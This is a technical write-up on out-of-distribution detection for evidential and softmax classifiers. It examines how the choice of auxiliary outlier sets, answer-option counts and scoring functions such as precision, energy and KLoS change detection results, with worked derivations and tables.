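The mean is 4.1 points above the baseline, but CIFAR-100 accounts for nearly all of the improvement. LSUN and SVHN alone average 80.7%, practically the same as using no outliers, so the mean overstates how generally outliers help. The mean also depends on which sets the experimenter includes. A fourth set as poor as SVHN would lower it to 83.1%, and a fourth as good as CIFAR-100 would raise it to almost 87%.

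The worst-case score is more useful to a developer who can't tell in advance whether an outlier set is good. It can only stay the same or fall as more sets are added, and a single absurd set, such as pure noise, could determine it. The experimenter should therefore choose sets that a developer might plausibly use, before seeing any results.

The range measures sensitivity but not the level of performance. A score that stays at 60% with every outlier set has a range of zero. Leaving out CIFAR-100, the only set that helped much, would cut the range from 14.1 to 4.4 points and make the score look more robust without changing the score itself.

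The gains show whether outliers were worth using, provided the baseline is comparable. As noted above, Corbière and colleagues may have trained their baseline towards a different precision target. Counting the harmful sets is simpler but counts a loss of 0.1 points the same as a loss of 10, so the count should include only losses larger than variation between seeds could explain.

A sixth summary requires at least two scores and measures whether their ranking stays the same when the outliers change. For several scores, Kendall's τ is the number of pairs ranked in the same order under both outlier sets, minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the ranking is unchanged and −1 if it is completely reversed.

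In Corbière and colleagues' experiment, KLoS did at least as well as mutual information and maximum class probability with every outlier set, so it kept its rank. A change in the order of the other two would mean little, because they were only 0.3 points apart without outliers. Mukhoti and colleagues' comparison of two networks shows how easily a ranking can change when the difference is small. WideResNet-28-10 detected TinyImageNet better than ResNet-50 without outliers and with two of the three outlier sets, but was 0.1 points worse with CIFAR-10.

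With only a few outlier sets, it makes sense to report each gain separately, with its spread over seeds. If there are too many sets for that, it is better to report the mean with the worst gain than with the range, because the worst gain shows whether any set made results worse.

### Other differences between outlier sets

Swapping one set of training outliers for another usually changes more than their content. The most serious problem is overlap with the test data, which inflates AUROC. It also makes results from different studies incomparable, according to *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that training and test outliers shared categories in the first version of OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark for image classifiers. This turned detection into ordinary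 supervised classification. The newer version keeps the categories separate.

Outliers can also overlap with the in-distribution data. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a benchmark, SCOOD, in which some of the unlabelled auxiliary images are in-distribution. Training on all the auxiliary images as outliers gives the classifier conflicting targets for similar images. A poor result may then come from contamination rather than from the outliers themselves.

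The test data can also overlap with the in-distribution data. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images that overlap with the CIFAR collections. Corbière and colleagues used 10,000 TinyImageNet test images, and their workshop paper describes no such filter. If the same 1,203 were among them, about 12% of the supposedly unfamiliar images overlapped with CIFAR. This would affect the results for all the outlier sets, though not necessarily equally.

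Outlier sets can differ in how many distinct examples they contain, and training runs can differ in how many outliers they show the network per step. Both numbers should be equal across the rows if the aim is to compare content. The time-series paper treats its smaller near-OOD pools as a chance to compare small and large pools, but the difference in size makes any effect of similarity harder to isolate. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that outlier exposure relies on large, varied collections, such as the web-text collection C4, and that developers can't always obtain such collections. A separate comparison of small and large samples from the same collection would show how much size contributes.

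Image processing can also leave recognisable traces. Zhang and colleagues excluded resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet that had circulated in earlier work, because obvious artefacts made them trivial to detect. Corbière and colleagues shrank their own LSUN and TinyImageNet images. If the LSUN training images and the TinyImageNet test images shared resizing artefacts, the network trained on LSUN should have benefited, but it gained only 2.3 points. Shared artefacts are therefore unlikely to explain CIFAR-100's lead.

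Tuning on OOD data can favour one outlier set over another. If a developer tunes the outlier weight λ with CIFAR-100 as the outlier set and then reuses it with SVHN, part of the difference in results may be due to the tuning. Each outlier set needs its own search for λ, with the same number of trials and a validation set from a separate collection.

In an appendix, Corbière and colleagues tested detectors that slightly perturb each image before scoring it. A suitable perturbation improved detection of SVHN, but perturbations only worsened detection of LSUN, TinyImageNet and STL-10, another set of object photographs. Tuning the perturbation on SVHN would therefore have made the detector worse on the other three.

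Whether an outlier set appears to help can also depend on the metric. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares detection methods on OpenOOD. For its ImageNet-200 classifier, outlier exposure slightly improved the average FPR95 on far-OOD test sets, from 35.4% to 35.2%, but worsened AUROC, from 90.1% to 88.2%.

AUROC and FPR95 can also rank scores differently. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outliers, the energy score had a slightly higher far-OOD AUROC than maximum class probability (91.2% against 90.7%) but a much worse FPR95 (41.7% against 31.7%). RecOE, the method in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also improved one metric and worsened the other. Gains should therefore be computed, and harmful outlier sets identified, separately for each metric.

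### When the number of answer options differs

For evidential language models, the number of answer options K in a multiple-choice question is another confounder, because vacuity (K/α0) rises with K even if the evidence stays the same.

Suppose an in-distribution question has a precision of 14 and an OOD question has a precision of 16. If both have four options, their vacuities are 0.29 and 0.25, so the in-distribution question appears more uncertain. If the evaluator counts five options for the OOD question, its vacuity becomes 0.31 and it appears more uncertain instead.

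McNamara found this mistake while reproducing published results for IB-EDL, a form of evidential training that limits how much information the model retains. The released code assigned five options to questions from ARC, a collection of science questions, although 7,750 of its 7,787 questions have four. To measure the effect, McNamara fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, whose questions have four options, and treated other question sets as OOD. No auxiliary outliers were involved. The scoring used the same predictions each time and changed only the K assigned to the OOD questions:

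| OOD questions | Standard method, K = 5 | Standard method, K = 4 | IB-EDL, K = 5 | IB-EDL, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 84.0% | 49.4% | 97.2% | 54.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.9% | 58.1% | 97.6% | 63.1% |
| MMLU mathematics | 95.2% | 89.8% | 93.9% | 72.3% |

These are AUROCs of vacuity from McNamara's own implementation. With the wrong K, the standard method seems to detect ARC-Easy well, but with the right K it does no better than chance. The error also changes the order of the test sets. IB-EDL appears to detect ARC-Easy better than mathematics at K = 5, but it detects ARC-Easy less well than mathematics after the correction.

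In this test, the wrong K multiplies every OOD vacuity by 5/4 and leaves the in-distribution values unchanged. It would multiply expected pairwise KL divergence, which equals (K − 1)/α0, by 4/3, a larger error, but would not change precision.

Adding the same number of empty options to both groups is harmless. If a question has vacuity u with K options, then adding m options without evidence changes it to

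u′ = u(K + m)/(K + mu)

This function increases with u, so all questions keep their order and AUROC stays the same. McNamara confirmed this on ARC-Challenge, where AUROC remained at 58.1% when both groups went from four options to five, six, seven or eight. When only the OOD questions gained empty options, AUROC rose to 85.1% with five and 92.6% with eight.

The extra option can also affect other scores. In the released IB-EDL code, it takes its evidence from the model's output for the letter E, which also changes the class probabilities. On ARC-Challenge, this raised the AUROC of maximum class probability from 60.3% to 87.9% for the standard method. Dividing entropy by its maximum for the given number of options did not remove the problem. McNamara recommends reporting K for both groups and comparing vacuities only when K is equal.

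A second model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, showed the same pattern. The correction lowered the standard method's AUROC on ARC-Easy from 86.3% to 37.6%. McNamara trained each method only once per model and implementation, so the corrected AUROCs are less certain than the existence of the artefact. For example, IB-EDL's corrected AUROC on mathematics questions differed by 14.2 points between the two implementations.

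Matching K sometimes means changing the test set rather than correcting a setting. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, and McNamara reduced them to four by excluding questions whose correct answer was option E.

### What current benchmarks vary

OpenOOD v1.5 fixes the auxiliary outliers for each task. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers train with TIN-597, a set of 597 ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues built it by taking the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in TinyImageNet and removing 203 related to the CIFAR classes. ImageNet-200 classifiers train with the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-1K has no auxiliary set because Zhang and colleagues found it hard to collect outliers that don't overlap with the test data.

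The benchmark does vary the test data, with six test sets for each CIFAR task and five for each ImageNet task. Methods on the three smaller tasks also have three training runs each. The benchmark therefore supplies the baseline, one row of outlier results and several columns of the table above. It can compare methods that use the same outliers, but it can't measure how much any method depends on the choice of outliers.

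The results suggest that this dependence matters. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC to 88.3%, from 80.3% for maximum class probability without outliers. Far-OOD AUROC rose less, from 77.8% to 81.4%, and remained below the 85.7% reached by G-ODIN, which uses no outliers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the strong near-OOD result to the similarity between TIN-597 and TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. They propose studying outliers further from the test data, which would require additional rows.

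In 2026, Wan and colleagues used the same fixed outlier sets for their main comparisons. The time-series benchmark doesn't fill the table either, because it varies the outliers and the test data together.

Adding two auxiliary outlier sets to OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 task would take six more training runs per method, with the current three seeds per set. The test sets and evaluation code could stay the same, but the results for each new outlier set would have to exclude any test set from the same collection.

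## Why does the same score give different answers after different outlier sets?

A score such as precision has a fixed formula, but training determines the parameters that go into it. Under the reverse-KL outlier loss, the precision that minimises the loss for an input depends on how common that input is in the labelled data relative to the auxiliary outlier set. Changing the outlier set changes this ratio, and therefore the best precision. This explains only part of the effect, because many test images resemble neither the labelled data nor the outliers. The network's output for those images depends on which features it learned.

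### The best output for a single input

Suppose a classifier can set its Dirichlet parameters separately for every input. For an input x, let p_in be its probability density under the in-distribution data and p_out its density under the auxiliary outlier set. Let p(c|x) be the probability that x has the label c when it comes from the labelled data.

During training, x appears with the label c in proportion to p_in · p(c|x), and as an outlier in proportion to p_out. The loss multiplies the outlier part by λ. With the KL terms written out as before, and without constants, x contributes

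(p_in + λ·p_out) · [−h(α)] − p_in · b · Σ_c p(c|x) [ψ(α_c) − ψ(α0)]

The entropy term applies to x in both roles, and the evidence term only when x carries a label. Dividing by p_in + λ·p_out doesn't move the minimum and leaves

−h(α) − w·b · Σ_c p(c|x) [ψ(α_c) − ψ(α0)], where w = p_in/(p_in + λ·p_out)

Up to a constant, this is the KL divergence from the network's output to a Dirichlet distribution with the parameters 1 + w·b·p(c|x). A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions coincide, so the best output is

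α_c = 1 + w·b·p(c|x), and therefore α0 = K + w·b

If λ is 1 and training uses as many outliers as labelled examples, this w is the probability that a training input identical to x came from the labelled data. It varies with the input and is unrelated to the fixed training weight w in Corbière and colleagues' loss.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove the result for the labelled-data term alone, where w = 1 and the best parameters are 1 + b·p(c|x). The derivation above extends their argument to the outlier term. An input that occurs in both data sources gets an average of the sharp target and the flat one, just as the image labelled cat half the time and dog half the time got the averaged target (51, 51, 1, …, 1).

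Dividing the top and bottom of w by p_out gives w = r/(r + λ), where r = p_in/p_out is the density ratio. Precision rises with r and depends on the input only through r. The settings b and λ change the values of α0 but not how it ranks inputs, so for this ideal classifier the AUROC and FPR95 of precision depend only on the data. The same holds for vacuity and expected pairwise KL divergence, which rank inputs exactly as precision does.

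### One image with three outlier sets

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, b = 100 and λ = 1, and an image has p_in = 10⁻⁶ and an unambiguous label. The table shows the ideal outputs for three outlier sets that differ in how often they contain such an image. The last column is for an ordinary softmax classifier trained with the outlier exposure loss.

| p_out | w | Precision α0 | Mutual information | Maximum probability, evidential | Maximum probability, softmax |
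|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0099 | 11.0 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 60.0 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.999 | 109.9 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

With the same labelled data, the same image looks unfamiliar after training with the outlier set in the top row and thoroughly familiar after training with the one in the bottom row. The softmax classifier's answer also reverses, so the derivation gives no reason to think only evidential classifiers are sensitive to the outlier set.

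AUROC depends on how OOD inputs rank against in-distribution ones, so a change in one image's score doesn't by itself make detection worse. For example, an automobile from CIFAR-10 might have p_in = 10⁻⁶ and a teapot from another collection p_in = 10⁻⁹ (the numbers are invented). With a broad set of photographs as outliers, both might have p_out = 10⁻⁷. The automobile then gets a precision of 101 and the teapot 11, so the detector separates them. A set of house numbers would contain hardly anything like either image. If p_out is 10⁻¹² for the automobile and 10⁻¹⁵ for the teapot, the density ratio p_in/p_out is a million for both, and both get a precision of 110. The ratio can't distinguish them because the teapot is a thousand times rarer than the automobile in both the labelled data and the outliers.

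### The same ratio in other methods

Many ways of training on outliers lead to this ratio. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) works out what several of them would estimate if training succeeded perfectly.

The simplest method is a binary discriminator, a network that learns to tell labelled data from outliers. Its ideal output is w if λ matches the proportion of outliers to labelled examples. Background-class training adds a class to the classifier for all outliers. Ideally, this class gets probability 1 − w, and each known class gets w·p(c|x). Outlier exposure has no extra class, and its ideal softmax output is w·p(c|x) + (1 − w)/K.

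The table below lists the resulting scores, where m is the highest of the class probabilities p(c|x). The two evidential rows come from the derivation above, and the others come from Bitterwolf and colleagues.

| Training method | Score | Value for an ideal network |
|---|---|---|
| Binary discriminator | Probability of labelled data | w |
| Background class | One minus the background probability | w |
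| Background class | Highest probability of a known class | w·m |
| Outlier exposure | Maximum class probability | w·(m − 1/K) + 1/K |
| Energy-based training | Energy score | rises linearly with w |
| Reverse-KL outlier loss | Precision | K + w·b |
| Reverse-KL outlier loss | Maximum class probability | (1 + w·b·m)/(K + w·b) |

Some of these scores depend only on w, and the others also depend on m, the classification confidence. If training and test outliers come from the same source, w alone is the best possible score. Including m makes the score suboptimal in that case, but also less dependent on the particular outliers used in training.

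Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a case where including m does harm. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side shows a national design and the other is the same everywhere, so for the common side every country is equally probable. The training outliers are poker chips. Ideal outlier exposure gives a uniform output both for the common side, whose label is ambiguous, and for a poker chip, which is an outlier. A background class separates the two easily, and so would the precision of an evidential classifier. With ten countries and b = 100, the evidential classifier gives the common side the parameters (11, …, 11) and the chip (1, …, 1).

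The ratio also shows what happens when the outlier set is noise. Under uniform noise, every possible image is equally likely, so p_out is constant and ranking by the density ratio is the same as ranking by p_in, with the rarest images rated most suspicious. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. It reached an AUROC of 100% on noise but averaged 45.9% over seven other test sets, slightly worse than chance. Two standard generative models that estimate p_in directly did little better, averaging 57.1% and 58.0%. Uniform noise almost never produces anything like a photograph, so the discriminator had no unfamiliar photographs to learn from.

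Bitterwolf and colleagues compared training methods on the same network, with almost nine million photographs from the OpenImages collection as outliers, and the differences were small. The table gives the FPR95, averaged over the test sets and, for the methods that used outliers, over five training runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, maximum class probability | 53.0% | 67.6% |
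| Outlier exposure | 15.5% | 35.2% |
| Background class, one minus its probability | 19.2% | 31.1% |
| Background class, highest known-class probability | 16.0% | 35.5% |

Outlier exposure is 3.7 points better than the background probability on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 points worse on CIFAR-100. Neither method is clearly better, and the difference between them is small compared with the gain from training on outliers at all.

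### Inputs that neither source covers

If p_in and p_out are both zero for an input, w is zero divided by zero, and the loss does not constrain the output. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend an outlier distribution that gives every possible input some probability. No real collection of images comes close to doing this, because a 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, and even nine million photographs cover very little of the space of possible images. For almost any test image, the network has to extrapolate from the training examples that share some feature with it.

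Bitterwolf and colleagues tested such extrapolation by using SVHN house numbers as the only outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives AUROCs. The columns for no outliers and outlier exposure use maximum class probability, and the last two use scores whose ideal value is w.

| Test set | No outliers | Outlier exposure | Background class | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (same source as the outliers) | 91.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
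| LSUN classrooms | 91.6% | 91.7% | 89.4% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.8% | 88.3% | 85.4% | 55.2% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 88.0% | 89.6% | 90.3% | 65.7% |
| OpenImages | 83.2% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 48.6% |
| CelebA (faces) | 79.4% | 83.6% | 83.8% | 65.1% |
| Uniform noise | 87.7% | 91.3% | 58.3% | 38.6% |
| Smoothed noise | 78.3% | 91.2% | 99.8% | 98.9% |

All three methods trained on house numbers recognise new ones perfectly. On the photographs, outlier exposure scores close to the classifier trained without outliers, except on faces, where it gains about four points. That classifier is a published model from an earlier study, and the table doesn't report variation between runs, so differences of a point or so mean little.

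The background class and the discriminator have the same ideal score, use the same outliers, and share their internal features with a CIFAR-10 classifier. Yet their AUROCs on LSUN classrooms are 89.4% and 37.3%. At 37.3%, the discriminator usually ranks a classroom as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 test image. Since the density ratio is the same in both cases, the 52-point gap must come from how the networks score inputs for which the training data don't determine the answer.

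A much larger outlier set reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With OpenImages as the outliers, the average AUROC on CIFAR-100 images was 67.8% for the discriminator and 78.0% for the background probability. Both were below the 89.6% that the same kind of classifier reached without outliers, using maximum class probability. Outlier exposure, whose score retains the classifier's own confidence, reached 90.1%. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the product w·m as the safest score for an unknown situation.

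Evidential classifiers trained on the same pair of datasets can also differ. Shen and colleagues trained one with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, CIFAR-100 as the outliers and the reverse-KL loss, and tested it on TinyImageNet. Mutual information averaged an AUROC of 74.0% over five runs. Corbière and colleagues had reported 92.6% for the same three datasets and the same score. This 18.6-point gap is larger than the 14.1 points between the best and worst outlier sets in their own experiment.

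Shen and colleagues also trained a network without outliers, using belief matching, whose loss they prove equivalent to the reverse-KL loss without its outlier term. This network reached 87.4% on TinyImageNet. The method trained with CIFAR-100 as its outlier set scored 13 points lower, even though CIFAR-100 was the outlier set that helped most in Corbière and colleagues' experiment. The two methods also had different training settings, so the outliers may not explain the whole gap.

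One likely contributor is batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals using their average and spread over a batch of training examples. Shen and colleagues found that removing these layers improved detection for the network trained on outliers. They also observed large swings in its loss, which they attribute to a conflict between fitting the labelled images and fitting the outliers. How well CIFAR-100 works as an outlier set can therefore depend on the design of the evidential network.

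The weight on the outlier loss, λ, matters more in practice than in the ideal case. For images with unambiguous labels, λ has no effect on the ideal ranking of outlier exposure. But when Bitterwolf and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 2 for a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with OpenImages outliers, the average FPR95 fell from 52.4% to 33.3%. For CIFAR-10, it stayed between 14.3% and 16.2% at every value they tried.

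### Shortcuts, and a hypothesis about the house numbers

Shortcut learning occurs when a network solves its training task with a feature that separates the training examples but is of little use on other data. Outlier training is prone to it because the in-distribution data and the training outliers usually differ in many incidental ways, and the network can lower the loss by using any one of them.

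Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a shortcut based on how images were shrunk. Different interpolation methods leave different fine patterns in the pixels, so if the labelled images and the outliers were shrunk with different methods, a discriminator could reach 100% training accuracy by recognising these patterns instead of the content. Outlier exposure and background-class training would bring their outlier loss close to zero in the same way. This success would not carry over to new OOD images. Hendrycks and colleagues' classifier failed similarly after memorising a noise pattern.

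A low training loss is not evidence that an outlier set was useful. It may even be a bad sign, because a model can solve an easy task with crude features.

House numbers are very easy to tell from CIFAR-10 photographs because they contain digits, often on a plain background, and have little of the fine texture of fur, leaves or water. The networks may have learned to treat smooth areas as a sign of a house number, which would explain the two noise rows in the table above. Both kinds of noise are unlike any photograph, but the discriminator's AUROC was 98.9% on smoothed noise and 38.6% on unsmoothed noise. For the background class, the figures were 99.8% and 58.3%. Bitterwolf and colleagues do not say which feature the networks used. They attribute the uneven results to the ease of the task and call them a form of overfitting to SVHN.

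This may explain why AUROC fell from 80.6% to 78.5% when Corbière and colleagues trained their evidential classifier with SVHN as the outlier set, which the density ratio alone can't explain. Without outliers, w is 1 wherever there are labelled data, and an ideal network that extended this value everywhere would have a precision of 110 on every image and an AUROC of 50%. The actual network reached 80.6% because its precision fell short of 110 more often on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. With SVHN, w is still close to 1 for most photographs, so detecting TinyImageNet still depends on these shortfalls.

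Training on house numbers may have made the shortfalls less informative. The network had to learn a feature that lowers precision for digits or smooth areas. If it then used the absence of that feature as a sign that an image came from the labelled set, it would have given unfamiliar photographs a precision closer to that of CIFAR-10. The two sets' precision distributions do overlap, but they could also overlap if the network had learned nothing useful from the outliers, and networks trained without outliers showed a similar overlap.

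A fairly simple experiment could test this hypothesis. Pasting a digit onto a CIFAR-10 photograph, or blurring the photograph, should lower its precision much more in the network trained with SVHN than in one trained with CIFAR-100. The SVHN network should also detect other collections of printed digits well. If neither happens, the loss of 2.1 points needs another explanation, such as chance or the difference in training targets.

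Training with SVHN as the outlier set doesn't always hurt detection. It slightly improved the detection of TinyImageNet in both of Mukhoti and colleagues' softmax classifiers, and in the table above, outlier exposure lost almost no detection performance on any test set. A shortcut does less damage when the score also includes the classifier's confidence, which the network still has to learn from the labelled images.

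The opposite problem arises when the outliers have too little in common with a test image for any learned feature to apply. For example, a classifier trained on cups and skyscrapers failed to reject hamsters. The density ratio can't be used to decide such cases either, because hamsters were practically absent from all of its training data.

### Does low precision represent a lack of knowledge?

Evidential methods are meant to do more than detect out-of-distribution inputs. Their precision is usually interpreted as measuring how much evidence the network has about an input, as the number of rolls does for the three-sided die. Jürgens and colleagues tested this interpretation by defining a reference distribution that such a measure should match. It is the distribution of predictions for one input that would result from drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and training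 an ordinary classifier on each. If the predictions vary widely, a training set of that size leaves much unknown about the input. They conclude that evidential methods do not reproduce this distribution.

One reason is that the formula for the best output doesn't include the number of training examples, even though the reference distribution narrows as the training sets grow. For an unambiguous CIFAR-10 image with w = 1, the ideal precision is 110 whether the network has seen five thousand examples of each class or five million. Mutual information therefore stays at about 0.03 instead of falling to zero. The die's α0 of 60 included 57 observed rolls, but the 100 units of evidence for the CIFAR-10 image come from the developer's choice of b. Adding outliers replaces b with w·b, which still doesn't depend on the amount of data.

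Shen and colleagues confirmed this on real images. They trained several evidential methods on increasingly large training sets and measured mutual information on held-out images. Accuracy rose with more data, but mutual information stayed almost constant. Their result also applies to methods that seem different, because they proved that several published losses amount to the reverse-KL loss without outliers.

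The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the labels, also depends on the training settings, though it should depend only on the data. Evidential methods calculate it as the average entropy of the class probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution generates. For an unambiguous image in a ten-class problem, the correct value is zero, but the ideal network gives 0.43 at b = 100 and 0.07 at b = 1,000. Shen and colleagues found the same dependence in their experiments.

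They therefore propose interpreting evidential classifiers as energy-based detectors. Energy-based training sets one target energy for labelled inputs and another for outliers. The energy of an evidential classifier's output is −ln α0, so with ten classes and b = 100, the precision targets of the reverse-KL loss correspond to energies of −4.7 for labelled images and −2.3 for outliers. Ideal networks of both kinds rank inputs by w, but they assign different energies between the two targets.

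Two further experiments support this reading. Shen and colleagues replaced the reverse-KL loss with a squared error between the logarithms of the parameters and their targets, and the networks detected OOD images about as well. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on the Dirichlet distribution's probabilistic meaning. In the second experiment, they varied the target evidence b from 10 to 10,000 for networks with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. Larger targets generally improved detection, although they add no information about the images. Since b doesn't affect the ideal ranking by precision, the improvement must again come from how real networks train and extrapolate.

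Shen and colleagues dispute part of the theoretical criticism in an earlier paper by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, which argued that evidential uncertainty does not behave properly as data accumulate. They report that two of the paper's proofs treat the differential entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point as zero, when it is minus infinity. They find that one of the theorems does not hold once this error is corrected. But their own result supports a stronger version of another theorem, because the uncertainty does not vanish for any positive weight on the regularising term.

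As a remedy, Shen and colleagues trained 100 ordinary classifiers on random subsets of the data, then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of the classifiers' predictions. This spread resembles the reference distribution and depends on the amount of data, and the resulting uncertainty fell as the training set grew. The drawback is that the method requires training a hundred extra networks.

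Evidential scores can fairly be defended as detectors because detection needs only a ranking, as Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge. However, that ranking depends on the outliers chosen for training. A low precision indicates, at best, that an input resembles those outliers more than the labelled data, and another outlier set can reverse the order of two inputs.

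## Do some scores depend on the outlier set less than others?

Every score discussed so far takes the same Dirichlet parameters as input. If training leaves the network giving unfamiliar images the same range of outputs as familiar ones, every score has an AUROC of 50%. The scores do differ in which changes to the output they can detect, and KLoS can detect more kinds than the others. Corbière and colleagues concluded from one experiment that KLoS is more robust to the choice of outliers. This is a reasonable idea, but there is little other evidence for it.

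### What each score needs from an unfamiliar input

Precision, vacuity and expected pairwise KL divergence work only if α0 is lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Mutual information has much the same requirement, because for fixed class probabilities it falls as α0 rises. The reverse-KL outlier loss enforces a low α0 only on the training outliers. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier warning that a network that outputs its α_k directly can give them arbitrary values on unseen inputs. Whether α0 is low on other unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the choice of training outliers.

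Maximum class probability and predictive entropy are calculated without the precision, α0. They detect unfamiliar inputs when the class probabilities are more even on those inputs than on familiar ones, so they can work even if training on the outliers didn't lower the precision. They still depend on the outlier set, because the loss also pulls the class probabilities of outliers towards uniform. But the labelled data shape these probabilities too, whichever outliers the developer chooses.

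Differential entropy has the narrowest requirement. It is highest for the flat Dirichlet distribution, so it works when unfamiliar inputs get nearly flat outputs and can fail badly when they get other unusual outputs.

### The energy score is precision on a logarithmic scale

The energy score comes from work on ordinary classifiers. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

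E(x) = −T · ln Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

where z_k are the logits and T is a constant called the temperature. With T = 1 and α_k = exp(z_k), the sum is α0 and the energy is −ln α0. Taking a logarithm doesn't change the order of the inputs, so energy and precision have the same AUROC and the same FPR95, and they depend on the outlier set in exactly the same way.

The logarithm of the maximum class probability is the largest logit plus the energy. Liu and colleagues argue that the two parts work against each other, because familiar inputs tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower energy. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned a maximum probability of 1.00 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to an SVHN house number. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which correspond to precisions of about 72,000 and 1,200.

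Liu and colleagues also argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of labelled inputs. It may often do so, but cross-entropy does not determine α0, and so does not determine the energy. They propose fine-tuning with outliers to widen the energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their loss penalises labelled inputs with energy above one margin and outliers with energy below another.

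For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, energy training gave an average FPR95 of 3.3%, against 8.5% for outlier exposure with maximum class probability. Both methods used the same outliers, so energy training can make better use of a broad collection, but this comparison didn't test either method with a poor one.

### KLoS measures the distance from the labelled target

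The scores above look for particular signs of unfamiliarity, such as little evidence or an even spread of probability. KLoS, short for "KL on Simplex", instead compares the output with what training demands of a labelled example, and treats any departure as uncertainty. Its definition is

KLoS(x) = KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(γ))

where γ has the value τ for the predicted class and 1 for every other class. Corbière calls Dir(γ) the prototype of the predicted class. The full closed form is

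KLoS = ln Γ(α0) − Σ_k ln Γ(α_k) − ln Γ(K − 1 + τ) + ln Γ(τ) + Σ_k (α_k − γ_k)[ψ(α_k) − ψ(α0)]

Corbière derives the value of τ from the loss for evidential classifiers trained without outliers. In Corbière's notation, λ is the weight this loss puts on its flat prior (called w earlier), not the weight on outliers. The loss is smallest when the correct class has the parameter 1 + 1/λ and every other class has 1, so Corbière sets τ = 1 + 1/λ. With b = 1/λ, this is the familiar target b + 1.

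Regrouping the closed form shows how closely the score and the loss are related. With ŷ for the predicted class,

KLoS = b · [ψ(α0) − ψ(α_ŷ)] + KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)) + c

where c = ln Γ(K) + ln Γ(τ) − ln Γ(K − 1 + τ) is the same for every input. Apart from c, this is the training loss divided by λ, with the predicted class in place of the correct one. KLoS is therefore the loss that the network would incur on an input if its own prediction were the right label, shifted so that a perfect match scores zero.

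The thesis's shortened version has the wrong sign on ln Γ(K). With ten classes, this would lower every score by 25.6 and give the prototype a negative distance, which is impossible for a KL divergence. The ranking of inputs, and so the AUROC, would not change.

Defined this way, KLoS can miss a confident mistake. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog and its output equals the dog prototype, KLoS is zero, even though the distance to the cat prototype is large. Corbière's KLoSNet is an auxiliary network meant to correct this by estimating the distance to the correct class's prototype.

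### Six outputs compared

The values below are arithmetic from the formulas, using the full closed form for KLoS with K = 10 and τ = 101.

| Parameters α | Maximum probability | Mutual information | Energy | KLoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, …, 1), flat | 0.10 | 0.374 | −2.30 | 253.8 |
| (11, 1, …, 1) | 0.55 | 0.190 | −3.00 | 38.0 |
| (51, 1, …, 1) | 0.85 | 0.063 | −4.09 | 2.4 |
| (101, 1, …, 1), prototype | 0.92 | 0.035 | −4.70 | 0 |
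| (1001, 1, …, 1) | 0.99 | 0.004 | −6.92 | 12.3 |
| (51, 51, 1, …, 1) | 0.46 | 0.035 | −4.70 | 66.8 |

The flat output is the easiest to check by hand. The first term of the regrouped formula is 100 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9) = 282.9, the KL divergence from flat is zero, and c is −29.1, so the total is 253.8.

The output (1001, 1, …, 1) has ten times the evidence that training aims for. Mutual information, energy and maximum class probability all give it a more certain score than the prototype, so an unfamiliar image with this output would be scored as exceptionally familiar. KLoS gives it 12.3, higher than its score for an output with half the target evidence.

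Such outputs occurred in Corbière's experiment with three overlapping clouds of points, where a linear classifier assigned more evidence to points further from the decision boundaries. As a result, mutual information decreased far from the training data, while KLoS increased.

The penalty for too much evidence is mild, though. It is 12.3 for ten times the target evidence, compared with 38.0 for a tenth of it, as in (11, 1, …, 1). Beyond the target, KLoS grows only with the logarithm of the evidence.

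The bottom row is the ideal output for a familiar image that half the annotators call a cat and half a dog. It has the full target precision, and its mutual information is almost the same as the prototype's. Its KLoS score is 66.8, the logarithm of the number of ways to choose 50 items from 100. KLoS would rate an unfamiliar image with evidence for only one class as more uncertain than this familiar one only if the unfamiliar image's evidence were more than about 94% below the target. Precision would rank the two correctly if the evidence were below the target by any amount.

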